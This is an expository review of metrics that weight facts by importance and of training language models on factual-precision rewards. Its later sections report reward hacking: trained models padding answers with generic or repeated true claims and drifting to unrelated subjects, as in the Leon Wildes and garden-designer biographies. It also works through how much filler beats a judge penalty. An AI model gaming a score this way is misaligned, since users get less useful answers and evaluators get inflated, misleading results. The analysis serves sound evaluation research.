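Evaluators wrote such lists by hand long before chatbots. In *Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions*, Voorhees describes a pilot in which eight systems answered 25 questions such as "Who is Colin Powell?". For each question, an assessor read all the answers and listed the facts, called nuggets, that belonged in a definition. The assessor then marked a nugget as vital if a good definition had to contain it. For the actor Christopher Reeve, the vital nuggets were his profession, his accident and his treatment, while his autobiography was listed but not vital.

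Only vital nuggets counted toward recall, and each counted once, however often an answer repeated it. Counting every claim in an answer proved too hard for the assessors, so Voorhees used length as a rough substitute for precision. Each nugget in the answer, vital or not, earned an allowance of 100 characters. If the answer was longer than its total allowance, its precision P was the allowance divided by the length. With R for recall, the score was

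F = 26PR / (25P + R)

This formula treats recall as five times as important as precision, a value that Voorhees calls arbitrary.

The Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), a series of evaluations run by the US standards institute NIST, adopted the method the same year. *Overview of the TREC 2003 Question Answering Track* (Voorhees, 2003) lists definition questions as one of three question types in the main task. Researchers later called the non-vital nuggets "okay".

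The emphasis on recall meant that padded answers could still score well. Xu, Licuanan and Weischedel (2003), in *TREC2003 QA at BBN*, describe a baseline that copied sentences mentioning the subject, skipping near-repeats, until it had about 4,000 characters. It scored 0.49, more than any entry except the three from their own company, BBN, which scored 0.52 to 0.56. Xu and colleagues suggest that the long answers may have "fooled" the score. The formula makes this plausible, since a 4,000-character answer with all six nuggets about Reeve scores 0.82 despite a precision of only 0.15. If recall and precision counted equally, it would score 0.26.

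In *Evaluating Content Selection in Summarization*, Nenkova and Passonneau weight facts by what people write rather than by what they call important. Several people summarize the same news articles, and a fact's weight is the number of summaries that mention it. In one set of four summaries, all four said that two Libyans had been accused of the Lockerbie bombing, and three gave the year of the indictment, so these facts got weights of 4 and 3. This is called the pyramid method because it sorts facts into tiers by weight.

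A summary's score is the total weight of its facts divided by the highest total possible with the same number of facts. Facts outside the pyramid have zero weight but still count toward the number of facts, so filler lowers the score. Suppose a pyramid has two facts of weight 4 and several of weight 3. A summary with one fact of each weight and one piece of filler scores 7/11, or 64%. Without the filler, it scores 7/8, or 88%. But a summary with only one fact, of weight 4, scores 100%, so the method penalizes omissions only if all summaries are about equally long, as these 100-word summaries were.

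### A padded biography

The Solheim biography shows the effect of weights. Suppose Solheim also founded a herbarium in Tromsø, which the model's biography leaves out. An editor gives her profession, the flora and the herbarium a weight of 3 each. Her nationality, her home town, her graduation in 1896, the flora's date and her death get 1 each, for a total of 14. The editor also weights the answer's two unsupported claims, giving 3 to the post at the botanical garden and 1 to the graduation in 1894.

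| Answer | Factual precision | Weighted precision | Weighted recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 75% | 71% | 71% |
| Four trivial claims added | 83% | 71% | 71% |
| Four paraphrases of "Solheim was a botanist" added | 83% | 85% | 71% |
| The herbarium added | 78% | 76% | 93% |
| "Botanist" changed to "zoologist" | 63% | 50% | 50% |

With the weights, trivial claims no longer raise the score, and getting her profession wrong lowers it more. Leaving out the herbarium lowers recall by 22 points but barely changes factual precision. But paraphrasing an important claim raises weighted precision even more than factual precision, because each copy also has a weight of 3. Paraphrases can raise recall too, unless each listed fact counts only once. So a weighted score still needs a way to remove duplicates.

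### Importance by agreement among models

Paying several people to write about every question is expensive. Ning, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *MAD-Fact*, therefore build the pyramid from answers by language models:

1. Three "expert" models (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3 Opus) answer the question.
2. An extractor splits their answers into claims, and the program merges claims that mean the same.
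3. A claim weighs 4 if all three experts made it, 3 if two did and 2 if only one did.
4. The extractor splits the answer under evaluation. Three copies of a model, in roles such as critic or news author, can search the web and debate each claim, and the majority verdict stands.

The precision formula is the weighted one above. For recall, Ning and colleagues use

weighted recall = weight of supported claims / (γ × weight of the experts' list), but at most 1

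where γ is the share of the list's weight that counts as complete. They report results for γ = 1 and γ = 0.8. Like K in F1@K, γ sets a target, but this one depends on the question.

Among nine models tested on 250 questions from LongFact, GPT-3.5 Turbo had the highest weighted precision (90.8%) but the lowest recall (24.9% at γ = 1), so it came last overall. GPT-4 Turbo came first, with 87.7% weighted precision and 44.5% recall. Ranking the models by precision alone would have put GPT-3.5 Turbo first, even though it omitted the most.

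To validate the metric, two people rated the models' answers to 50 of the questions, and their ratings correlated with the weighted F1 score at 0.70 (p = 0.036). That p-value fits a correlation over nine points, presumably one average per model, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.07 to 0.93. Ning and colleagues don't report how well an unweighted score correlates with the ratings, so we can't tell whether the weights improved the correlation.

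The formulas have two gaps that affect how padding is scored. First, the paper doesn't specify the weight of a claim that no expert made. If it is zero, both errors in the Solheim biography drop out of the calculation and its weighted precision is 100%. The published precisions, between 76% and 91%, suggest that such claims do have some weight, but then true filler has weight too. Second, the recall formula adds up the supported claims in the answer rather than the listed facts it covers. If the formula is applied literally, the four paraphrases of "Solheim was a botanist" would raise the biography's recall from 71% to 100%.

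Agreement is also an imperfect sign of importance. All three experts would surely call Solheim a botanist, but they might also all call her a scientist, and that generic claim would get the top weight too.

### When the key claim is wrong

Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, have a model judge importance directly. GPT-4o labels each claim in an answer as vital, okay or less important for the question, whether or not the claim is true. They call their metrics VITAL, and the two main ones are

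vital precision = supported vital claims / all vital claims in the answer

vital recall = vital nuggets that the answer contains / all vital nuggets for the question

GPT-4o writes the nuggets from source documents and labels them. Two stricter versions record only whether any vital claim in the answer lacks support and whether any vital nugget is missing.

One question was who wrote the song "I Wanna Dance with Somebody". The extractor found 22 claims in the answer, and GPT-4o labelled two as vital, one for each songwriter. The less important claims included "Whitney Houston is a singer" and "The song has an infectious melody". If both songwriters were wrong and the other 20 claims were correct, factual precision would be 91% and vital precision would be 0%.

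To test the metrics, Wanner and colleagues had GPT-4o answer 6,733 questions from six datasets. GPT-4o then made two altered copies of each answer, one without the most important piece of information and one with a false version of it. When asked which tribe Geronimo belonged to, for example, the false version says Sioux instead of Apache. These are the results for questions with a single answer:

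| Measure | Original | Key fact removed | Key fact falsified |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 82.6% | 82.8% | 76.6% |
| Vital precision | 72.8% | 72.2% | 48.7% |
| Recall of all nuggets | 27.7% | 19.1% | 23.5% |
| Vital recall | 52.4% | 27.5% | 36.7% |
| Answers with an unsupported vital claim | 45.0% | 42.2% | 89.5% |
| Answers missing a vital nugget | 54.3% | 68.1% | 68.5% |

Falsifying the key fact lowered FActScore by 6 points and vital precision by 24. Removing the fact lowered vital recall by 25 points but did not noticeably change FActScore or vital precision, because precision does not account for omissions even when it counts only vital claims.

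The yes-or-no measures flag about half of the original answers. Many of these flags may be false alarms, though some of the answers may contain real errors. Questions with a single answer had 3.1 vital nuggets on average, so a correct answer can still fail. Almost a third of the answers that had lost their key fact still passed as complete.

Wanner and colleagues also calculated FActScore for the first claim, the first two claims and so on. The falsified answers started at around 60%, and their scores rose as more claims were included. The true background information that follows a wrong answer dilutes the error as padding would, even if nobody intends it. An answer with one false claim among 22 still has a precision of 95%.

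For open-ended requests such as biographies, where padding is easiest, the weights made little difference. Falsifying a key fact lowered FActScore from 83.6% to 78.8% and vital precision from 82.7% to 75.4%. GPT-4o had labelled about 11 of the 29 claims in a typical answer as vital, so one vital error still had little effect on the score. Wanner and colleagues point out that nobody has established whether a person's occupation matters more in a biography than their birthplace or accomplishments.

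The labels also depend on the rest of the answer. In the song example, the year of release was "less important" when the answer named the songwriters and "okay" when it didn't. In the falsified version, "The duo penned the song" became vital. If the verifier accepted such vague claims, vital precision would be well above zero even though both songwriters were wrong.

The test is somewhat circular because GPT-4o chose the most important fact to change and then judged which claims were most important. It detected its own changes, which shows that it is fairly consistent, but readers might have chosen other facts. Wanner and colleagues didn't check the labels against people's judgments.

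### Lists taken from sources

*Beyond Precision* takes the reference list from retrieved documents instead of from other models' answers. An extractor turns the documents into facts, and the program merges near-duplicates. A model then rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance (how directly it helps answer the question) and for salience (how central it is to the topic). With r and s for the two ratings, a fact's weight is

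w = α(r − 1)/4 + β(s − 1)/4

The experiments mostly set α and β to 1, so a fact rated 5 for relevance and 3 for salience weighs 1.5, and a fact rated 1 for both weighs 0. Recall uses the weighted formula above. Under the judging instructions, a listed fact counts as covered only if the answer states or clearly implies it.

Precision counts every claim equally, so padding can still raise the combined score. In the Solheim example, four trivial claims would raise the harmonic mean of precision and weighted recall from 0.73 to 0.77. But recall stays at 71%, unlike in F1@K, so such padding could never raise the score above 0.83.

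The experiments tested six models on biographies, LongFact questions and prompts from a third dataset, LongForm. Models usually covered the few most important facts better than the whole list. Writing more improved coverage only a little. On LongFact, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made around 60 claims per answer and covered 44.4% of the listed facts, when all facts counted equally. GPT-4o-mini covered 42.6% with around 38 claims, and its precision was ten points higher.

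However, the precision figures look implausible. On biographies they range from 6.3% to 14.1%, far below FActScore's results for older models. The lists for biographies contained 11.4 facts on average, and the models made about three times as many claims. The retrieved text probably contained too little information to support most of these claims, since far more were unsupported than contradicted. *Beyond Precision* concludes that models are much better at precision than at recall, but on LongFact three of the six models had higher recall than precision.

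The method's instructions may also keep important facts off the list. They tell the extractor to prefer unusual facts and avoid general statements "that apply to many things". The text in the example that follows introduces Adam Brody as an American actor, but the example list of facts leaves this out, giving only his date of birth, a role and two award items. This keeps platitudes off the list, but it also omits what many readers would want to know first. The paper doesn't compare its lists or ratings with human ones.

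### Who decides what matters?

People disagree about which facts are important, but the disagreement can average out across questions. In the pilot that Voorhees describes, a second assessor made a separate list for every question. The best system scored 0.69 with one set of lists and 0.76 with the other, but only two systems, with almost equal scores, swapped ranks. This is reassuring for comparing systems, but less so for scoring single answers, where one disputed nugget among three changes recall by a third.

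Importance also depends on the reader. A gardener who asks about Solheim probably wants to know about her flora, and a historian of universities may care more about where she studied. A fixed list can serve both only if they state what they want in the question. Wanner and colleagues do not specify how large the weights should be, because the weights would have to match users' preferences and might vary with the topic or type of question.

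Lists written by models may omit facts that the models tend to miss. If none of the three experts in MAD-Fact mentions Solheim's herbarium, leaving it out doesn't lower an answer's score. MAD-Fact treats the merged list as exhaustive and describes no step for verifying the experts' claims. A false claim that all three experts make would therefore get the top weight, and an accurate answer that left it out would have lower recall. I expect this to happen most often with obscure subjects, where models have learned little and may repeat the same few web pages.

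Nobody has measured how often such omissions occur in these lists, but the pyramid data show how much even three human-written texts can miss. One summary of a Philippine Airlines strike scored 0.76 against three others and 0.52 against nine. It lacked four facts that had seemed minor with three summaries but were among the most frequent with nine. When Nenkova and Passonneau ranked five summaries, the rankings from pyramids built from three summaries correlated at 0.77 on average with those from nine, and the rankings from four correlated at 0.87. They recommend four or five summaries for texts of this length. Three models trained on much the same web text may well vary less than three people do, so adding a fourth model might help less than adding a fourth person.

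### True facts that are not on the list

No list is complete. Nenkova and Passonneau found 34 to 40 distinct facts in four summaries of the same articles and about 60 in ten. An answer can therefore contain a true and useful fact that the list lacks, and the methods treat this fact very differently:

| Method | Effect of a true, useful fact that is not on the list |
|---|---|
| TREC nuggets | Uses up characters, so it can lower the score |
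| Pyramid | Lowers the score, because it weighs nothing but counts toward the number of facts |
| MAD-Fact | Not specified |
| VITAL | Can raise vital precision if GPT-4o labels it vital, but doesn't affect recall |
| *Beyond Precision* | Doesn't affect recall, and lowers precision if the retrieved text doesn't mention it and other claims have support |

Penalizing facts that aren't on the reference list would push models toward saying what everyone else says. It seems better to use the list only to measure recall and to check the remaining claims against a broad search. The search doesn't show which of those claims are useful, so trivial ones still need to be filtered out or given a low weight.

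### Reciting the expected list

A model trained to maximize a list-based score could learn what the lists usually contain. BBN's system for TREC was designed by hand to do something similar. When it found no existing definition of a person, it compared candidate facts with the typical vocabulary of 17,000 short biographies to try to predict which words matter. It also gave priority to patterns such as a person's date of birth.

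Reciting a standard list is less harmful than stating platitudes, because the facts have to be right. A biography that covers profession, main works and dates is usually a decent one. The danger is that a model fills in the expected items with guesses, especially if the score weights recall as heavily as the TREC formula did. For example, an answer with precision and recall both at 0.5 scores 0.5 on both the TREC measure and F1, which weights the two equally. If guessing raises recall to 0.6 and cuts precision to 0.3, the TREC score rises to 0.58, while F1 falls to 0.4.

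A standard list also lacks the facts that make a person unusual. Solheim's herbarium would appear only on a list written for her, and a model couldn't produce the facts on that list without having learned about her. Lists written for each question and kept out of the training data should therefore be harder to game than a standard list. None of the three recent papers trained a model on its own metric, so how well their lists would resist gaming is still unknown.

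## What do models learn when factual precision is the reward?

Training a model on a score takes thousands of scored answers, and factual precision is convenient for this because nobody has to list the expected facts first. Models trained on it make fewer unsupported claims. Some also give less detail or fill their answers with general statements, depending on how developers turn the score into a training signal.

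### From a score to a training signal

Offline training uses preference pairs, which developers prepare in advance. A model writes several answers to each question, a program scores them, and the higher-scoring answer of a pair becomes the preferred one. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method, then minimizes

−log σ( β log[π(y₊)/π₀(y₊)] − β log[π(y₋)/π₀(y₋)] )

Here y₊ is the preferred answer and y₋ the rejected one. π is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, and π₀ is the probability under the model it started from. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may move from its starting point. Minimizing this loss makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. The formula contains no information about why an answer scored higher, so if the preferred answers tend to be shorter or contain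 more platitudes, the model can learn those traits as well.

Online training, or reinforcement learning on the model's own answers, scores new answers during training. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model answers each question several times, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Suppose three of four Solheim biographies score 60%, and the fourth is identical except for five trivial claims that raise its score to 68%. The average is 62%, so the padded biography has an advantage of 6 points and the others of −2. The updated model will pad slightly more often, and the next round of training starts from that model. Online training can therefore amplify a trick that was rare at first, while fixed pairs contain only the tricks in the original answers.

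### Early offline training

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, trained two 7-billion-parameter Llama models on biographies and medical questions. They collected ten short biographies of each of 296 people and compared every pair, which gave up to 45 preference pairs per person. One version of the method ranked answers by FActScore, and the other ranked them by a model's own confidence. To measure confidence, a program turned each claim into a question, had the model answer it 20 times, and calculated the share of answers that matched the most common one.

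The table shows the average number of correct and incorrect facts per answer. The first column is for models trained only to imitate example answers.

| Model and task | Imitation only | Trained on FActScore | Trained on confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1, biographies | 13.8 / 12.2 | 14.8 / 3.8 | 10.6 / 2.9 |
| Llama 2, biographies | 12.2 / 5.2 | 17.1 / 2.0 | 11.3 / 2.1 |
| Llama 1, medicine | 10.8 / 6.3 | 10.9 / 4.5 | 12.3 / 6.9 |
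| Llama 2, medicine | 11.8 / 6.8 | 12.5 / 3.5 | 11.4 / 4.8 |

Training on FActScore raised the number of correct facts in all four rows, so leaving things out can't explain the gain in precision. Training on confidence lowered that number in three of the four. Both kinds of training also made sentences simpler and more direct, and some biographies no longer followed chronological order. GPT-4 rated the FActScore-trained Llama 1 as less conversational than its predecessor in 77.5% of 40 comparisons.

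Tian and colleagues also paid people to count the facts and errors in Llama 1's answers. By their count, training on FActScore raised accuracy from 58% to 85% on biographies and from 66% to 84% on medical questions, so the model had not just learned to fool the verifier. But people who count facts will also count a true platitude as correct, so this check can't detect padding.

To see how such training affects a general assistant, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on pairs of answers ranked by helpfulness, by factual precision, or by both. The facts in the table are from biographies. The win rate is how often a GPT-4 judge preferred a model's answers to those of the model trained only for helpfulness, on 805 varied instructions.

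| Training | FActScore | Correct / incorrect facts | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written examples | 44.7% | 21.1 / 26.8 | 27.1% |
| Plus helpfulness pairs | 42.3% | 24.6 / 35.0 | 50.0% |
| Plus factual precision pairs | 47.1% | 19.8 / 23.9 | 40.8% |
| Plus both kinds of pairs | 44.9% | 23.7 / 30.3 | 51.7% |

Training on pairs ranked by precision reduced the number of incorrect facts, but also the number of correct ones. Judges liked the resulting answers better than those of the starting model, but less than those of the model trained for helpfulness. The training made biographies about 4% shorter and answers on the three other test sets 21% to 29% longer.

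The final version of FLAME used both kinds of pairs and, for factual questions, replaced human-written examples with the model's own answers. It reached a FActScore of 47.9% and a win rate of 51.2%. It wrote a short biography of the little-known Marianne McAndrew and a detailed one of the better-known Ji Sung. The loss of detail in McAndrew's biography is desirable because the model had learned less about her.

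Lin and colleagues used the model's own answers because of an earlier experiment, in which they trained a smaller Llama 2 to prefer biographies written with the help of retrieved documents over its own unaided ones. Retrieval made the preferred biographies more accurate, yet the trained model's FActScore fell from 35.7% to 23.5%. Lin and colleagues suspect that the preferred answers contained facts unknown to the model. The model apparently learned to write in as much detail without learning the facts.

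Amatya and colleagues confirmed only part of the FLAME result when they retrained all four 70-billion-parameter models. Biographies scored 2.6 points higher than with standard training, compared with 5.6 in the original. But the win rate was only 37.7%, so the retraining did not support the claim that factual training preserves helpfulness. They had to replace the unreleased reward models with their own and use a newer judge, so it's unclear which change lowered the win rate.

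The published model from FactAlign, another offline method, did better in their tests. Its answers still contained about 46 claims each, with 19% fewer unsupported claims and 6% more supported ones. FactAlign ranks answers by F1@100, which measures recall as well as precision.

### A reward with three terms

Xilun Chen and colleagues at Meta published *Learning to Reason for Factuality* in August 2025 and revised it in July 2026. They present it as the first recipe for online training on the factuality of long answers. Their model was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which they trained to reason at length before answering. With S supported claims out of T in the answer, the reward is

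S/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + S) + μJ

(The paper writes F instead of S.) An answer in the wrong format gets −1 instead.

The first term is factual precision, with 1 added to the denominator so that an answer without claims doesn't cause a division by zero. The second term rewards detail, but each additional supported claim adds less than the one before, so going from 10 to 20 supported claims adds about as much as going from 20 to 39. In the third term, J is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to a reference answer, and 0 otherwise. The judge is the untrained model, which first writes the reference answer and then picks the better of the two.

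Under the first two terms alone, a model could score highly by answering every question with the same accurate encyclopedia article. A milder version of this happened in an early experiment. When asked "Who is Leon Wildes?", the model replied that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available, then listed many correct facts about immigration law instead. The answer had high precision and many supported claims, but told the reader almost nothing about Wildes.

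Llama 4 wrote the 7,000 training questions. The model being trained first used 3,000 of them for supervised fine-tuning, learning to imitate the most precise of ten of its own answers to each question. It then trained online on the other 4,000, generating four answers per question. To make this practical, Xilun Chen and colleagues ran VeriScore's steps in parallel, which cut the time to score each answer from two minutes to less than five seconds.

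For comparison, they trained a version with DPO, using only pairs whose precision differed by more than 10 points and whose lengths differed by at most 10%. Without the length limit, the more precise answer would often have been the shorter one, and the model would have learned to be brief. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), which proposes a binary reward, applies the same limit to its DPO baseline to prevent "length hacking".

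Six benchmarks served as tests:

- LongFact, with 250 questions about specific objects
- FAVA, with 141 questions that need factual knowledge
- AlpacaFact, with 241 fact-seeking instructions from users
- Biography, with the 183 people from the FActScore data
- FactBench-Hard, with 532 prompts from real chats that often lead models to make things up
- Factory-Hard, with difficult questions that people have checked

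VeriScore in its original form measured precision and the number of supported claims, and GPT-4o compared the answers with those of the untrained model.

### Which terms did the work?

Averaged over the six benchmarks, supervised fine-tuning raised precision from 45.0% to 55.9% but cut the supported claims from 23.5 to 17.5 per answer. DPO after this step reached 67.8% and 25.7 supported claims, but judges preferred its answers to the untrained model's in only 37.8% of comparisons. Online training with different rewards gave these results:

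| Terms in the reward | λ | μ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision, detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision, relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
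| All three | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

In their introduction, Xilun Chen and colleagues warn that a model rewarded only for precision learns to write much shorter and less detailed answers. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) cites the paper for this claim. But in the table, rewarding precision alone raised the number of supported claims from 23.5 to 30.0, and only supervised fine-tuning reduced it. The 1 in the reward's denominator may have contributed to the increase, because it lowers the reward most for short answers. An answer with a single true claim earns 1/2, and one with 50 true claims earns 50/51.

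Most of the gain in precision seems to come from fewer unsupported claims. Precision calculated from the average claim counts rises from 52% to 75% with the precision reward. If supported claims had stayed at 23.5 and only unsupported claims had fallen, to 10.1, it would have risen to 70%. So padding can account for only a small part of the improvement, though vaguer statements may have replaced some of the errors.

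The win rate nevertheless fell to 43.5%, which the paper attributes to facts less relevant to the question. The model trained with the detail term had raised its scores with general statements, and its win rate fell further, to 36.9%. Its training included no examples of deliberate padding, unlike that of the models Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned on padded texts.

The detail term probably didn't cause the whole difference between these two runs. If 12 of an answer's 20 claims are supported and λ = 0.01, adding a claim that is sure to be supported raises the detail term by 0.0007 and the precision term by 0.019, about 26 times as much. The detail term could matter for claims that are about as likely to be supported as the rest, since these barely change the precision term. Some of the difference may also be chance, and the paper reports no repeated runs that would show how much results vary.

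The relevance term has a clearer effect. Adding it to precision raised the win rate from 43.5% to 54.4% and lowered precision by only 1.6 points. Xilun Chen and colleagues chose this version as their main model, so the detail term in their three-term reward has zero weight (λ = 0). A large detail bonus brought the problem back, with 44.2 supported claims and a win rate of 45.7%. Other teams also use relevance. The baseline in *Only Say What You Know* combines VeriScore with detail and relevance, and *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) has a judge check whether an answer is relevant after a filter has removed low-confidence claims.

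The comparison with DPO shows that precision is a poor measure of an answer's quality. The DPO model and the main model have almost the same precision (67.8% and 68.1%), but their win rates differ by 17 points. Brevity can't explain the gap, because the DPO model made more supported claims than the untrained model.

### Signs of padding in the main model

The main model improved most on Factory-Hard, where its precision rose from 22.2% to 54.8% and its supported claims from 7.8 to 20.2. DeepSeek V3, which has 671 billion parameters, reached only 22.3% and 10.9 on the same questions. Online training supplied rewards but no documents about these topics, so the much smaller main model is unlikely to have learned enough facts to produce such a large lead. A shift to general statements would better explain the scores. Factory-Hard was also the only benchmark where the main model's win rate was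 below half (47.1%), and the DPO model had its lowest win rate there too (30.1%). The paper doesn't look into this result.

In one example about Bellevue Hospital in New York, the untrained model gave a founder, an exact founding date and a number of annual emergency visits, all of which the paper marks as invented. The trained model left these out, but it gave three facts twice each: the street address, the founding in 1736 to care for the poor, and the hospital's role in medical education. It also said that the hospital offers a broad range of specialties and can handle emergencies, which is true of most large hospitals. These repeated and generic claims are relevant to the question, so a relevance check wouldn't remove them.

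All the results rely on automatic judges. Because of the cost, Xilun Chen and colleagues did not have people check the claims or compare the answers. They used different language models for training and testing, which makes it less likely that the trained model exploited one verifier's errors. But using different models doesn't prevent padding with true claims. The only protection against padding is GPT-4o's preference, which nobody compared with readers' preferences.

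### When filler is worth more than the judge's approval

We can calculate from the formula how much filler the relevance term can prevent, though the numbers below are not findings about trained models. They use the main model's weights (λ = 0, μ = 0.1) and the answer with 12 of 20 claims supported. They assume that every filler claim counts as supported and that the padded answer loses the judge's preference, which lowers its reward by 0.1.

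| Filler claims added | First term | Gain | Gain minus 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.571 | – | – |
| 3 | 0.625 | 0.054 | −0.046 |
| 6 | 0.667 | 0.095 | −0.005 |
| 7 | 0.679 | 0.107 | +0.007 |
| 20 | 0.780 | 0.209 | +0.109 |
| 60 | 0.889 | 0.317 | +0.217 |

An answer needs more than six filler claims to make up for losing the judge's preference. Twenty raise the first term of the reward from 0.57 to 0.78, a gain about twice as large as that loss. If the answer would have lost to the reference anyway, even the first filler claim carries no penalty.

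Better answers gain less from filler. An answer with 36 of 40 claims supported would need 187 filler claims to make up for the lost 0.1, and with 38 of 40 supported, no amount of filler would be enough. So the relevance term does little to discourage filler in weak answers, though it works well for good ones.

This seems to conflict with the ablation, in which the small relevance term raised the win rate by 11 points. A likely explanation is that GRPO compares answers to the same question, and four answers from one model may differ by only a few filler claims. With so small a difference, the judge's preference affects the reward more than the filler does, so the model may never pad heavily enough for padding to increase its reward.

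The incentive is strongest when the model knows almost nothing about the subject. If it admits this and stops, the answer contains no claims and the first term is 0. If it guesses and gets 10 of 40 claims right, roughly the untrained model's average on biographies, the first term is 0.24. If it changes the subject and states 14 true facts about the person's profession, the first term is 14/15, or 0.93. The 0.1 from the judge can't change this order, so admitting ignorance scores lowest and an answer like the one about Leon Wildes scores highest.

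### An attempt to replicate the results

Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce the training in 2026, using the same base model and fine-tuning data. They could run only 400 steps, 11% of the original number, and trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. Precision rose from 35.8% to 36.9% on biographies and from 61.9% to 64.7% on AlpacaFact, compared with original gains of about 20 points on each. The number of supported claims fell by about a tenth on both. Since the reward hardly rose during this short run, the result shows only that a tenth of the training isn't enough, and it doesn't contradict the published one.

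Their first run accidentally left out the relevance term, and some of its answers drifted to other subjects just as the one about Wildes had:

| Biography requested | What the answer covered instead | First term of the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Diego Suarez, a garden designer | What garden designers do | 0.93 |
| Shaolin, a humorist | The Shaolin Temple in China | 0.84 |
| Alexandre Hohagen | The origins of his two names | 0.75 |
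| Kubota Beisen | Japanese art of the period | 0.74 |
| Rangi Te Kanawa | The soprano Kiri Te Kanawa | 0.67 |

A judge preferred none of these answers to the reference, so the full reward would have given them nothing for relevance, but they would still have scored high on its first term. In the second run, which included the relevance term, the reward still rose with the number of supported but irrelevant claims. Amatya and colleagues call this reward hacking and note that 36% of the model's biographies contained such claims.

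Their data are stronger evidence for the incentive than for the learned behaviour. The 36% was at the low end for methods that produced long answers, which ranged up to 46%. The untrained model also wrote filler, with about 1.4 supported but irrelevant claims per biography, compared with 1.1 after training. On AlpacaFact, the figures were 4.0 before training and 4.4 after. So most of the filler was there before training, and this short run hardly changed it.

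The counts are probably too high as well. Two of the researchers labelled a sample of claims by hand, and where they agreed with each other, they confirmed only 55% of the claims that the automatic check had marked as irrelevant. Xilun Chen and colleagues don't report a count of irrelevant claims for their fully trained model, which trained for about nine times as many steps and so had more opportunity to develop padding.

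## Which other rewards resist padding?

Padding raises factual precision because adding true claims lowers the share that are false. A reward can prevent this by giving no credit to any answer that contains an error, however many true claims it also contains. It can also give credit for particular facts, or compare an answer's level of detail with that of the original model's answer. All of these rewards stop some kinds of padding, but most give the model a new reason to write less or be vague.

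### One error costs the whole reward

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* gives an answer a reward of 1 if a verifier finds no contradiction with a set of documents, and 0 if it finds one. The researchers saved up to ten web pages in advance for each training question. During training, a search picks the eight most relevant passages, and the verifier, Qwen3-32B, compares the whole answer with them. The method doesn't split the answer into claims, so the reward doesn't depend on how many there are.

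If a biography of Ingrid Solheim gives the wrong graduation year, it earns a reward of 0, even if the model adds that she was a person and a scientist. Adding the same sentences to a correct biography leaves its reward at 1, so padding neither raises nor lowers the reward.

The researchers trained two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 4 billion parameters, and compared the binary reward with a VeriScore reward:

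| Model and test | Original | VeriScore reward | Binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, error rate on biographies | 76.2% | 51.7% | 45.8% |
| 8B, error rate on questions about varied, often rare subjects | 47.6% | 29.5% | 29.2% |
| 8B, average of the two | 61.9% | 40.6% | 37.5% |
| 8B, AlpacaEval | 54.7 | 42.2 | 53.9 |
| 8B, Arena-Hard | 18.7 | 14.9 | 17.9 |
| 4B, average error rate | 66.2% | 46.9% | 37.7% |
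| 4B, AlpacaEval | 41.7 | 38.4 | 43.0 |

For the 8B model, the binary reward reduced the error rate (one minus factual precision) only slightly more than the VeriScore reward did, but it preserved far more of the model's scores on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. In both benchmarks, a language model judges answers to general requests, and AlpacaEval adjusts its win rate for length.

According to the paper, a model can exploit VeriScore with correct but irrelevant information or with trivially true, high-level statements. In the paper's example, the VeriScore-trained model described the subject in general terms, while the model trained on the binary reward gave structured, detailed guidance.

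The comparison is less fair than it looks because the VeriScore reward, as the paper describes it, is just the percentage of correct claims, with no terms for detail or relevance. In experiments by Xilun Chen and colleagues, adding a relevance term raised the win rate by 11 points with little loss of precision, so a VeriScore reward with that term might have done nearly as well.

The researchers also stopped training when a checkpoint lost more than 10% on any test of general ability. AlpacaEval was one of these tests, so the stable AlpacaEval score under the binary reward is partly due to the stopping rule. The VeriScore run ended after 1,000 steps instead of the usual 2,000, and even so its final model had lost 23% on AlpacaEval.

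### Why an empty answer also earns 1

An empty answer contradicts nothing. The verifier's instructions explicitly say that omitting information is not a factual error, so "I don't know" earns as much as a flawless biography. The reward therefore needs a second component that keeps the model from falling silent. Training maximizes the average of

r − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

where r is the reward and, as in DPO, π is the model in training and π₀ the original one. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far apart the two are, and β sets the price of moving.

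The best possible model under this objective has a known form:

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β)

Every answer that earns 1 gets the same boost, so passing answers keep their original proportions. Answers that earn 0 become rarer by a factor of exp(1/β), so at β = 0.001 they practically disappear. In theory, the trained model writes what the original model would have written, without the failing answers. If the original model rarely padded its answers, this reward doesn't encourage the trained model to start.

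Even this ideal model writes less when it is unsure, because long answers fail more often. Suppose the original model writes a biography with 20 claims 90% of the time and one with five claims 10% of the time. If claims pass independently, the ideal model writes these shares of short biographies:

| Chance that each claim passes | Long biography passes | Short biography passes | Short biographies after training |
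|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 82% | 95% | 11% |
| 95% | 36% | 77% | 19% |
| 90% | 12% | 59% | 35% |
| 80% | 1% | 33% | 76% |
| 60% | 0.004% | 8% | 99.6% |

This is roughly what we'd want. The model stays detailed on subjects it knows well and becomes brief on the others.

The published results are consistent with this. On biographies, the 8B model's claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6 per answer, while its correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, so it made about 16 fewer unsupported claims. Padding can't produce this pattern because it adds claims. But the counts don't show whether the correct claims are as specific as they were before.

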